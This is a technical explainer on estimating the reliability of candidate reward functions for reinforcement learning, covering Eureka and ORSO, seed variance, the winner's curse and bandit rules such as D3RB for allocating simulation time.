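# Estimating the reliability of candidate reward functions and choosing which to test in simulation

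## Why candidate reward functions need testing, and what is uncertain about them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that lead to higher numbers. The rule that produces the number is the reward function, and somebody has to write it. This is easy for a board game, where a win or a loss is enough, but hard for a robot that should walk or open a door. In the harder cases, designers mostly write a rule, train on it, look at the result and try again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts from eight research groups of how they designed the reward for a self-driving policy, and all eight had tuned it by hand in this way.

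Large language models can now write many reward functions at a time as program code, so the bottleneck is testing them. A candidate reward function is one of several proposed for the same task and not yet known to work. The direct way to find out how good it is is to train a complete controller on it in simulation and score the result. The methods that follow estimate a candidate's quality before or during that training run, and use the estimate to decide which candidates get simulation time.

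### A robot that should walk at one metre per second

Take a four-legged robot whose task is to walk forward at 1 metre per second. A simulator, which is a program that computes the robot's physics, keeps track of the state: joint angles, joint speeds, the tilt and velocity of the body. The controller picks an action, here a target position for each of twelve leg joints, and the simulator works out the state a fraction of a second later. The policy is the controller's rule for turning states into actions, usually a neural network. Each step brings a reward $R(s_t,a_t)$, and the return is the sum of these rewards over an episode, with later ones discounted slightly:

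$$J(\pi;R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\gamma$ is a number just below 1, and the expectation averages over randomness in the starting position, the policy and the physics. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise $J$, which is its only information about what the designer intended.

The plainest reward would pay 1 if the robot covers ten metres in ten seconds without falling, and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is sparse: it is zero almost everywhere. It matches the goal closely, but an untrained robot flails and falls over within a second or so, every attempt returns 0, and the algorithm cannot tell a better flail from a worse one. Designers therefore write a shaped reward, which pays for partial progress at every step. For the robot it might be

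$$R = w_1\,e^{-(v-1)^2/0.25}\;-\;w_2\,\text{tilt}^2\;-\;w_3\,\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is forward speed. The three terms are reward components, for speed, stability and smoothness, and the numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are reward weights. All three have counterparts in a twelve-term human-written reward that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, print for a real robot, the Unitree Go1, with weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.0002. Other designers choose very different numbers. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) lists 5.0 for following the commanded speed, −0.0005 for joint torque and −100 for pushing a joint past its limit. Much of that spread comes from units, so the size of a weight says little about how much the component will matter in training.

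### The reward design problem

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, the paper that introduced the system URDP, take over a definition of the reward design problem from 2009. It has four parts: a model $M$ of the environment, a space $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions, a training algorithm $A_M$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and a function $F$ that gives a finished policy a single number. $F$ is the task score (many papers call it fitness). The problem is to find

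$$R^*=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}} F\big(A_M(R)\big)$$

and the quantity $F(A_M(R))$ is the training value of the candidate $R$. Yang and colleagues add a demand that the older definition lacked, which is to get there with as little simulation as possible.

For the walking robot, a usable task score is the sum of $e^{-(v-v^*)^2/0.25}$ over the episode, where $v$ is the robot's speed and $v^*$ is the target speed. Ma and colleagues applied this score to the Go1. Dividing the sum by the episode's planned length gives a score between 0 and 1. With a target of 1 m/s, a robot that holds the target speed scores 1, one that walks at 0.5 m/s scores 0.37, and one that stands still scores 0.02.

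The reward applies to single steps, but the task score applies to a finished policy, which is produced by a long, partly random optimisation. $F$ can therefore be found only by evaluating a policy, as *STRIDE* (2025), which uses the same definition, states explicitly. There is no formula for calculating a reward function's training value from its text.

Reward functions can combine their components in many ways. Yang and colleagues write a reward as $R(s,a)=h(r,\theta,s,a)$, where $r$ is the components, $\theta$ is their weights (which they call reward intensities) and $h$ is the code that combines them. Often $h$ is a weighted sum, but the final reward that a language model wrote for the Go1 in *DrEureka* multiplies its five components, so a robot with one joint past its limit receives zero reward in that step, however well it tracks its target speed.

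### How a sensible-looking reward trains a bad policy

The robot's reward can fail even though nothing in it looks wrong. With $w_1=1$, a good walk earns 1 per step minus some penalties, while standing still earns 0.02 with no penalties. An early, clumsy gait at 0.3 m/s earns 0.14 before penalties. If the penalties for tilting and jerking exceed 0.12 per step, that gait scores lower than standing still. A training algorithm that improves by making small changes to what it has already tried may then settle on standing still and never reach a good walk, even though a good walk is the best policy under this reward and earns many times more. Someone reading the code could predict this only by guessing how large the penalties would be for a gait the robot has not yet produced.

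A reward weight cannot be judged apart from the other weights in the function. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes more than 70 experiments that an AI agent ran on a simulated four-legged robot. In one early batch, weights of −10 on body height and −10 on tilt, together with a contact-force penalty of −0.1, produced a policy that ended every episode with the robot's body on the ground. Several batches later, the same two weights, combined with milder contact penalties and a stronger speed term, produced one of the best policies of the study. At −12, they became destructive again.

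The same study shows why a candidate's own return doesn't measure its quality. When the agent raised the two weights for following speed commands from 7.0 and 3.5 to 8.0 and 4.0, total reward rose from 153.4 to 174.1, but the error in the robot's speed also rose, from 0.263 to 0.282. Almost all of the apparent gain comes from the larger weights, since both grew by a factor of 8/7 and 153.4 multiplied by 8/7 is about 175. Different candidates measure return on different scales, so they can be compared only on a common task score.

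A candidate reward function can also lack a component it needs, or include one suited to a slightly different task. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated Unitree B1 robot rewarded only for forward speed tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an estimated 0.85 probability of breaking its stability limits. *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data* (2024) uses a speed term of 0.42 times forward velocity, which is sensible for a robot that should go as fast as it can. For a robot that should hold 1 m/s, the same term would give twice as much reward at 2 m/s as at the target speed.

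*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the general problem with an agent that must find an exit and earns shaping rewards for avoiding obstacles. The agent can collect those rewards without ever reaching the exit. A theorem shows that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the added reward is a difference in some function of the state between successive steps. But *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not help find a useful function. The theorem also does not cover a term like the smoothness penalty, which is not such a difference.

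That review also distinguishes between kinds of evidence for a reward function. The code may parse and run without numerical errors, and the reward may rise and fall with real progress in recorded behaviour. These checks take little compute and can rule out candidates, but they don't show what happens once a policy is trained to maximise the reward, because optimisation pushes the policy towards unusual behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designer intended.

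### Three different unknowns

Researchers in this area use "uncertainty" for at least three unknowns, and measuring one may give no information about the others.

Authorship uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the same author, often a language model, would write the same reward again. If you ask a model for a walking reward sixteen times, a speed term will probably appear in nearly every answer, while a penalty on joint velocity will perhaps appear in one or two. URDP uses this kind of repetition to screen candidates.

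Value uncertainty is uncertainty about $F(A_M(R))$, the task score a policy will reach when trained on the candidate $R$. Before any training, this score could be almost anything, and training runs narrow the range.

Goal uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the task score $F$ captures what people want. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) observes that writing a task score can be as hard as writing a reward, because success is often too vague or too complex to quantify. In *REvolve* (2024), the score comes from people's judgements of the trained policies. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the system derives the score automatically from a description of the task, so the score, like the reward, is a machine-written guess. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a carefully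 hand-written reward as only evidence of what its designer wants. The designer wrote it with certain training scenarios in mind, and it may produce unintended behaviour in new environments.

Suppose a language model writes the three-term reward above, with the same weights, in every sample. Authorship uncertainty is then close to zero, but we are just as uncertain as before whether those weights will lead the robot to walk or stand still.

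A reward component that appears only once may still help. For a simulated four-legged robot called Anymal, Yang and colleagues found that a reward containing a rarely repeated penalty on joint velocity differed from the human-written reward and trained a better policy. They picked this single example out of their results, so it doesn't show how often rare components help.

Finally, suppose that ten training runs on one candidate all end with a task score near 0.95. Its training value is now about as certain as it can be. But the score measures only speed, and the robot may be leaning at 30 degrees or wearing out its motors. Ma and colleagues tested something close to this on the real Go1, with a target speed of 2 m/s. They compared two rewards. One came from Eureka, an earlier system, without any safety instructions, and had terms for speed, smoothness and rotation but none for body height,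 posture or joint limits. The other was the five-component reward from *DrEureka*. When both policies had trained without randomised physics, the Eureka policy reached 0 m/s on the real robot and the *DrEureka* policy reached 1.21 m/s. Their explanation is that a policy can often raise its simulated score by over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so a search guided by that score tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

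### Epistemic uncertainty, randomness and calibration

Statisticians also distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in outcomes and remains however much data one collects.

Training value has both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Two runs on the same candidate end differently because the network's starting values and the actions it tries are partly random. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) notes that a given reward does not guarantee the best policy on every run. If the robot's task scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.2$ across runs, the average of $n$ independent runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 after four runs and 0.05 after sixteen. This shrinking error is epistemic, a point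 that *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes about error bars in general. The standard deviation of 0.2 is aleatoric and does not shrink with more runs, so even if the average is known to be 0.8, the next run could still score 0.5.

Repeated runs are evidence about the scatter only if they are independent. Khandelwal and Gupta report that reruns of their best configuration on three different graphics cards each gave a speed error of 0.263. Independent runs rarely agree to three decimals, so the reruns probably shared a random seed. If so, they show that the computation is reproducible but provide little evidence about how the candidate would perform with other seeds.

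Whether more data can reduce an uncertainty depends on the kind of data as well as on the uncertainty itself. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At location 0, every observation is a fair coin flip, whatever the bit; at location 1, an observation equals the bit. After a million observations at location 0, an observer still has exactly one bit of uncertainty about what location 1 will show, and one observation there removes it.

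Goal uncertainty about the robot includes whether people will accept its gait. Another hundred training runs scored only on speed would not resolve this, but one person watching a short video might. Similarly, sampling the language model again directly reduces authorship uncertainty. URDP assumes that it also provides information about training value, which has to be tested empirically.

A method is calibrated if, among candidates it gives probability $p$ of success, the fraction that succeed is $p$. For example, if a method gives each of fifty candidates an 80% chance of beating the human-written reward, it is calibrated at that level if about forty do and overconfident if only twenty-five do.

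A calibrated method can still be useless for choosing between candidates. If three candidates in ten work, a method that assigns 30% to every one is perfectly calibrated but gives no reason to prefer any of them. Scores may also rank candidates correctly without being meaningful as probabilities. A URDP uncertainty score of 0.9 for a component means that few similar components appeared among the samples, not that the component has a 90% chance of failing. Checking calibration is also awkward, because it requires training policies on candidates the method would have rejected, which is the training it was supposed to avoid.

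### What an estimate can decide

An estimate of a candidate's reliability is worth making only if it changes what happens next. The most drastic use of an estimate is to discard a candidate before training, because no later evidence can then correct a mistake. Ranking candidates tolerates more error, since the order only has to be roughly right and a low-ranked candidate is still tested if the simulation budget lasts.

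Once training is under way, the estimate can be used to decide whether to stop a run early or extend it. Zhang and colleagues warn that performance early in training may mislead. For example, with a heavy stability weight, the robot might stand almost still for the first third of a run but end up with the best walk of all.

These decisions need more certainty when the potential regret is larger. Regret is the task score lost by using a candidate other than the best one. If two candidates average 0.80 and 0.60, each with a standard error of 0.03, further runs are very unlikely to change the choice. If they average 0.80 and 0.78 with the same standard errors, further runs might well change it, but the likely loss from picking the wrong one is small, and the simulation time may be more useful for testing an untried candidate.

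The remaining option is to ask a person, which is slow and takes human attention. When the task score itself is in doubt, this is often the only option that helps, because the others all assume the score is correct. A designer with no estimate can still train a policy on every candidate, as Eureka does.

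## Eureka: training a policy on every candidate

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions in batches, trained a policy on every one whose code ran, and kept the one with the highest task score. They did not try to guess in advance which candidates were good. Eureka is the baseline for URDP and several other later systems.

### The search loop

GPT-4's prompt contains a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that lists the variables a reward can use, such as joint positions and velocities. It contains no example reward for the task. GPT-4 writes 16 candidates independently. Some crash, but at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment Ma and colleagues tried.

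Eureka trains one policy on each working candidate with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and scores that policy on the task. The highest-scoring candidate goes back into the prompt with a summary that the paper calls reward reflection, which lists the value of every reward component and the task score at regular points during training. Under the prompt's instructions, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if success stayed near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any component whose value hardly changed, because training could not optimise that component. GPT-4 then writes 16 new candidates based on the winner. After five rounds, the search returns the highest-scoring candidate from any round.

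The quality of the rewards depends on the feedback as well as the number of attempts. Two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than one round of 32. When Ma and colleagues reduced the feedback summary to the task score alone, the average human-normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

### Results and how they were measured

The test set had 29 simulated tasks. Nine of them, the Isaac tasks, use a variety of robots, and the other twenty, the Dexterity tasks, use a pair of robot hands. For each final reward, Ma and colleagues ran PPO five more times, took the highest task score among ten checkpoints of each run, and averaged the five results. On the Isaac tasks, they converted this average into a human-normalised score:

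$$\text{score}=\frac{F_{\text{Eureka}}-F_{\text{sparse}}}{|F_{\text{human}}-F_{\text{sparse}}|}$$

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, or 24 of 29 in total. Because a few tasks had extreme scores, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging to get the 52%. When Yang and colleagues ran Eureka with a different language model, DeepSeek-v3, it scored 17 on opening a cabinet, which would have dominated an average without these limits.

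The comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage because the PPO settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards. Ma and colleagues also computed Eureka's rewards and the human-written ones on the same training data. The correlations were mostly weak, and in a few cases negative, even where Eureka's reward trained a much better policy. How closely a reward resembles an expert's is therefore a poor guide to how well it trains a policy.

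### What a full search costs

Five rounds of 16 candidates require at most 80 training runs, and fewer if some candidates crash, because those need no training. Ma and colleagues repeated the search five times for each of the 29 tasks, for a maximum of 400 runs per task and 11,600 in total, not counting the final evaluations. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

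Of the 80 candidates in a search, 75 lose their round, and the next prompt includes neither their code nor their scores. Ma and colleagues finally report only one of the 400 candidates from the five searches.

A fixed budget is also a poor fit for some tasks. Yang and colleagues counted the training runs Eureka needed to reach its best result. The average was 69 on the Isaac tasks and 80 on the Dexterity tasks, but individual tasks ranged from 16 runs, where the first round contained the best reward, to 112.

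### One training run is a noisy measurement

Eureka ranks its candidates on one training run each, so random variation between runs affects the ranking. Researchers measure this variation by changing only the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in a run. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs with the same seed on a simulated hovering task produced identical policies, while five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the average.

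The variation can be much larger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs on a simulated running robot with identical settings and different seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016), even though only the seeds differed. This single split shows that such a result can occur by chance, but not how often. *CRAX* (2026) measured variation more broadly, using 20 seeds on each of eight environments. The 95% confidence interval around the average score extended about 90% of that average in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. According to *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), results vary more between runs in deep reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, and empirical studies often overlook this.

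Results vary less between seeds in some settings. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which covers agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, reports average seed variances of 0.001 to 0.006 for success rates on a scale from 0 to 1, and describes them as small. These variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.03 to 0.08, which are still large compared with the gap between two good candidates.

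Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds for comparing two algorithms, and the same reasoning applies to two reward functions. Suppose scores have standard deviation $s$ across seeds and the true difference is $\delta$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each candidate needs about

$$n\approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

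runs. If $s$ is 0.05, that means 16 runs per candidate for a difference of 0.05, 44 for 0.03 and 98 for 0.02. A guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026), similarly lists a two-point gain in accuracy among the results that a single seed cannot establish.

### Why the best observed score is too high

Noise makes single scores unreliable, and picking the highest one adds a systematic error. Suppose all 16 candidates in a round have the same training value $\mu$, and each observed score is $\mu$ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$. The probability that all 16 noise terms, measured in units of $s$, fall below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^{16}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the distribution of the largest one, and its average gives

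$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}]=\mu+s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\cdot 16\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{15}\,dz\;\approx\;\mu+1.77\,s$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. If every walking reward in a round has a true value of 0.5 and $s$ is 0.2, the winner's score will average 0.85. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of candidates: the factor is about 2.4 for the 80 candidates of one search and 3.0 for 400.

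Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how much for programs that a language model rewrites repeatedly, keeping each change that improves the score. In the simplest version of their model, true values are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$. The winner's observed lead over the average candidate is $1.77\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$, and a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of it is genuine. If the true differences are as large as the noise ($\tau = s$), half of the lead is luck.

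The two main remedies are to average several seeds for every candidate, or to retrain only the winner on fresh seeds and ignore its original score. Averaging reduces the noise, which lowers the bias and makes a better choice more likely. Retraining the winner removes the bias on average and takes far less compute, but it cannot correct a wrong choice. The table applies the model with $\tau$ and $s$ both equal to 0.2. With perfect knowledge, the best of 16 candidates would score 0.35 above the average.

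| Plan | Training runs | Winner's true lead over the average candidate | Average luck in its reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 candidates, 1 run each | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 candidates, 1 run each, then 5 fresh runs of the winner | 21 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 16 candidates, 4 runs each | 64 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 16 candidates, 16 runs each | 256 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 64 candidates, 1 run each, then 5 fresh runs of the winner | 69 | 0.33 | 0 |

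The last row partly supports Eureka's approach. With about the same number of runs, testing 64 candidates once each finds a slightly better reward than testing 16 candidates four times each, as long as fresh runs then correct the winner's score. This depends on the extra candidates being new, and a language model often repeats earlier ones. Spreading the runs evenly is also wasteful, because additional runs help most for candidates that could still turn out to be the best, and ORSO directs training time towards those.

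An estimate from fresh runs is still inexact. With $s=0.2$, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.09. Similarly, in Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring on 64 test items not used in selection removed the average bias, but individual estimates of the improvement were still off by about six percentage points.

Ma and colleagues retrain each final reward five times, so luck during the search does not directly inflate their published scores. But their main results use the best of the five searches. If they picked it by the same five-run averages they report, and all five rewards were equally good, the reported result would be about $0.5\,s$ too high. The human-written reward has only one version, so its score is not inflated in this way.

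### Evidence from re-evaluated rewards

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) shows that the best training settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning, and recommends separate seeds for tuning and testing. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how much performance is lost when a researcher chooses a setting from few runs. It estimates the true performance of each setting from 250 runs, then simulates experiments in which the researcher picks the setting with the best average over only three. The loss approaches zero as the number of seeds grows.

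In November 2026, Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* reported a test that searched over reward functions themselves, each defined by twelve numbers, for small grid-world puzzles. Random search and CMA-ES, an optimiser that gradually concentrates its samples where scores are high, each tried 120 candidates. Metoyer did three training runs with every candidate on each of two tasks, then ten fresh runs per task with each of the top three from each method.

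All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower on the fresh seeds, by 0.120, 0.096 and 0.179. The search's highest-scoring candidate fell from 0.707 to 0.587, below the best random-search candidate, which rose from 0.610 to 0.632. This check took 120 training runs, compared with 1,440 for the search.

Metoyer suggests, after the fact, that the drop fits a winner's curse. That can't be the whole explanation, because the random-search finalists were also the best of 120 and all three rose, by 0.022, 0.042 and 0.108. Shared seeds may also have contributed, since candidates in the same batch trained on the same seeds. Two of the three CMA-ES finalists came from one batch, so a lucky set of seeds could have raised both their scores.

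### When the search goes backwards

Selection noise also affects the later rounds of Eureka's search. When a candidate wins because of a lucky training run, GPT-4 bases the next 16 candidates on it and receives training statistics that seem to explain its success. The next round may then look worse even if its candidates are just as good. The lucky score also remains the score to beat, so a better candidate with an ordinary run can lose to it.

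Yang and colleagues ran Eureka with DeepSeek-v3 and report that performance regressed during the search in 23% of Isaac tasks, and that in 75% of those instances the language model had changed only the numbers in the reward, not its components. The percentages probably refer to repeated searches or single rounds rather than tasks, because the corresponding figure for their own system is 1%, which is impossible with nine tasks.

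One example, a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, looks like a real error and not just noise. Its human-normalised score was 2.273 in the first round, then 0.412, 0.032 and 0.127. All four rewards have the form

$$R=w\,v+e^{-k|v-\bar v|}$$

where $v$ is the robot's forward speed and $\bar v$ is the average speed of all the copies training in parallel. In the first round, $w$ and $k$ were both 1. A robot running 1 m/s faster than average gained 1 from the first term and lost 0.63 from the second, so speeding up paid. In the second round, the language model changed $w$ to 0.2 and $k$ to 0.5. The same robot now gained 0.2 and lost 0.39, so it did better by staying with the others. The next two rounds made this imbalance worse.

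Eureka would still return the first reward here, because it keeps the highest-scoring reward from any round. But each new round starts from the winner of the previous round, even when an earlier reward was much better, so the three later rounds used up to 48 training runs building on a worse reward.

A second example is harder to interpret. For a robot hand that turns an object, scores in rounds two to five were 1.045, 0.898, 1.019 and 0.955, and again only the numbers in the reward function changed. Differences of this size could come largely from the random seeds.

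Yang and colleagues also saw the language model cycle between the same few sets of numbers without making progress. The prompt probably contributes to this, since it includes only the latest winner and not the values that have already failed. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* addresses this with a running table of the variables used in all earlier rewards and the success each has contributed to. In URDP and CoUR, a numerical optimiser sets the weights instead of the language model.

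Finally, Eureka trains policies on duplicate candidates. For a four-legged robot called Ant, two of the 16 candidates in one round rewarded forward velocity with weight 1.0 and penalised large actions with weight 0.01. Only the variable names differed. Both candidates scored exactly 2.012, so the two runs probably shared a random seed and the second did not help to measure the noise.

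## ORSO: dividing training time among candidates

Eureka gives every working candidate a complete training run, even if its robot is still falling over when other candidates' robots already walk. ORSO trains all the candidates in short stretches and selects after each stretch which one to train next. Zhang and colleagues treat this selection as a multi-armed bandit problem.

### The bandit problem

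The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces $K$ machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts, and each pull of an arm brings a random payout. Pulling only the arm with the best average so far can mean missing a better one that had bad luck early on, but pulling all arms equally often wastes most of the pulls on poor ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which uses bandits to model the training of language models, writes the regret after $T$ pulls as

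$$R_T=T\mu_*-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}$$

where $a_t$ is the arm that the gambler pulls in round $t$, $\mu_{a_t}$ is its average payout and $\mu_*$ is the average payout of the best arm. A gambler who picks arms at random loses the same amount per pull forever, so regret grows in proportion to $T$. Under a good rule it grows more slowly, for example like $\sqrt{T}$, and the loss per pull shrinks towards zero.

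### Candidates as arms

In ORSO, each candidate reward function is an arm and has its own policy. A pull trains that policy for one hundredth of a normal training run, starting from where it last stopped, and then measures the policy's task score. A simulation budget of five training runs therefore allows 500 pulls. At the end, ORSO returns the candidate and the policy with the highest task score.

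Before training begins, ORSO runs a random policy with each candidate and discards those that crash or return infinite or undefined values. Once any candidate has received a full run's worth of training, GPT-4 writes a new set and all policies start again. ORSO also replaces a set early if all its candidates fall too far behind the best policy from earlier sets. Half of the new candidates are revisions of the best one so far and the other half are written from scratch, so the whole search is less likely to be based on a mediocre early winner.

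A slot machine's average payout is fixed, but a candidate's policy usually improves with training, so selecting a candidate changes its later scores. A candidate that ORSO doesn't select stays at its current task score, which may be a poor predictor of the score it would reach with more training.

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) describes the same difficulty for a bandit with two arms, one following an expert's advice and the other following the agent's own learned policy. Mediocre advice brings reward immediately, whereas the agent's policy needs many episodes to become good, so standard bandit rules can keep following the advice for a long time. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) reports this pattern in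 experiments on simulated robots, where the bandit chose among five copies of PPO with different step sizes. The standard rule UCB led early in training but then levelled off, because it had settled on the step size that worked best at the start.

### Five rules for choosing the next candidate

Zhang and colleagues tried ORSO with five selection rules.

| Rule | Which candidate it trains next | Setting in ORSO |
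|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | Each candidate in turn at first, then only the one with the best average score | 5 pulls each before committing |
| Epsilon-greedy | Usually the one with the best average, sometimes a random one | Random 10% of the time |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | The one with the highest sum of average score and a margin for uncertainty | Margin $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ after $n$ of $t$ pulls |
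| Exp3 | A random one, with higher probability for candidates that have scored well | Learning rate 0.1 |
| D3RB (doubling data-driven regret balancing) | The one with the smallest estimated total regret | See below |

Explore-then-commit chooses a candidate once, after each policy has completed 5% of a normal training run. Epsilon-greedy can switch candidates later, but with 16 candidates, one that doesn't have the highest current score receives only about one pull in 160. The margin UCB adds to a candidate's score shrinks as that candidate accumulates pulls, so UCB returns to candidates it has rarely tried. The margin is in the same units as the task score, so unless the scores are rescaled, the same setting causes a lot of exploration on a score between 0 and 1 but little on a score that reaches 10. Exp3 divides each score by the probability with which it chose that candidate, to compensate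 for uneven sampling, and always gives every candidate at least a small probability of being chosen.

### How D3RB works

*Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023) introduced D3RB, which tries to keep each candidate's total regret roughly equal to the others'. Candidates with less regret per pull therefore get more pulls.

The rule needs to know how far it can trust an average score. For candidate $i$ after $n_i$ pulls, let $\hat u_i$ be the sum of the task scores measured so far and $u_i$ the sum that error-free measurements would have given. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies the following at all times:

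$$\left|\frac{\hat u_i}{n_i}-\frac{u_i}{n_i}\right|\le m_i,\qquad m_i=c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K\ln n_i/\delta)}{n_i}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. For 16 candidates, a score between 0 and 1 and $\delta=0.1$, the explicit constants in the proof by Pacchiano and colleagues give a margin of 0.43 after 25 pulls and 0.22 after 100.

This covers only the error in measuring the policy at the stages of training it has already passed through, so it is not a confidence interval on the candidate's training value. It doesn't predict the score after more training. It also leaves out differences between random seeds, because ORSO trains only one policy per candidate. If that policy had an unlucky start, ORSO treats the bad result as a property of the reward function.

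One remedy is to enter the same candidate several times with different seeds. Afshar and Pacchiano calculate that if each copy fails independently with probability $\gamma$, then $\ln\delta/\ln\gamma$ copies, rounded up, are enough for at least one to succeed with probability $1-\delta$. With a 30% failure rate, at least one of three copies succeeds 97% of the time. But every copy is another arm that needs training time.

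D3RB describes each candidate's losses by a regret coefficient:

$$d_i=\max\Big(d_{\min},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i}(v^*-v_{i,k})\Big)$$

Here $v_{i,k}$ is the expected task score of candidate $i$'s policy after its $k$-th pull, $v^*$ is the score of the best possible policy, and $d_{\min}$ is a lower limit the user sets. The coefficient stays constant if the candidate's total regret grows like $\sqrt{n_i}$ and rises if regret grows faster.

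Since $v^*$ is unknown, D3RB works with an estimate $\hat d_i$ that starts at $d_{\min}$. At each step it does the following:

1. It pulls the candidate with the smallest potential $\phi_i=\hat d_i\sqrt{n_i}$, which is an estimate of the candidate's total regret.
2. It checks whether

$$\frac{\hat u_i}{n_i}+m_i+\frac{\hat d_i}{\sqrt{n_i}}\;<\;\max_j\Big(\frac{\hat u_j}{n_j}-m_j\Big)$$

3. If so, it doubles $\hat d_i$. In either case it then recalculates $\phi_i$.

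The left side of the test is the highest value that $v^*$ could have if $\hat d_i$ were correct. The right side is an average score that some candidate has almost certainly achieved, so $v^*$ must be at least that high. If the left side is smaller than the right, $\hat d_i$ must be too small.

Doubling a candidate's coefficient $d_i$ greatly reduces its share of training because its potential grows only with the square root of the number of pulls. A candidate with twice the coefficient reaches the same potential after a quarter of the pulls, and two doublings reduce its share to a sixteenth. Afshar and Pacchiano therefore give each candidate's share of training as proportional to $1/d_i^2$. This is approximate because D3RB keeps the potentials equal only to within a factor of three, so the pulls can differ from these proportions by a factor of up to nine.

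In practice, the shift in training toward the best candidate can be mild. When Afshar and Pacchiano used D3RB to choose between three neural network designs on four Atari games, the best design received between 41% and 58% of the training, compared with 33% under an equal split.

### An early leader that plateaus

Suppose there are two candidates for the walking robot. After $k$ pulls, candidate A's policy has a task score of $0.1k$, up to a ceiling of 0.5, which it reaches on the fifth pull. Candidate B's policy scores $0.03k$ but keeps improving up to 0.9, which it reaches on the 30th pull. The budget is 200 pulls, enough for two full training runs. The scores have no noise, so the example leaves out the margins $m_i$.

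A greedy rule pulls each candidate once, gets 0.1 for A and 0.03 for B, and chooses A. A's average then only rises, so the rule never returns to B and ends with a score of 0.5.

With $d_{\min}=1$, D3RB pulls A and B about equally often at first. B's average trails A's by up to 0.24, but the test allows a gap of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is still 0.32 after ten pulls, so B's coefficient never doubles. B's average overtakes A's when each has had 31 pulls. On A's 49th pull, its average is 0.480, and adding $1/\sqrt{49}$ gives 0.622. This is below B's average of 0.628, so D3RB doubles A's coefficient. A's potential rises to $2\times 7=14$, and B receives all the remaining pulls.

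| Rule | Pulls of A | Pulls of B | Best task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 199 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Explore-then-commit, 5 pulls each | 195 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Epsilon-greedy, 10% random | about 190 | about 10 | 0.5, with rare exceptions |
| Equal turns | 100 | 100 | 0.9 |
| D3RB, $d_{\min}=1$ | 49 | 151 | 0.9 |
| D3RB, $d_{\min}=0.25$ | 192 | 8 | 0.5 |

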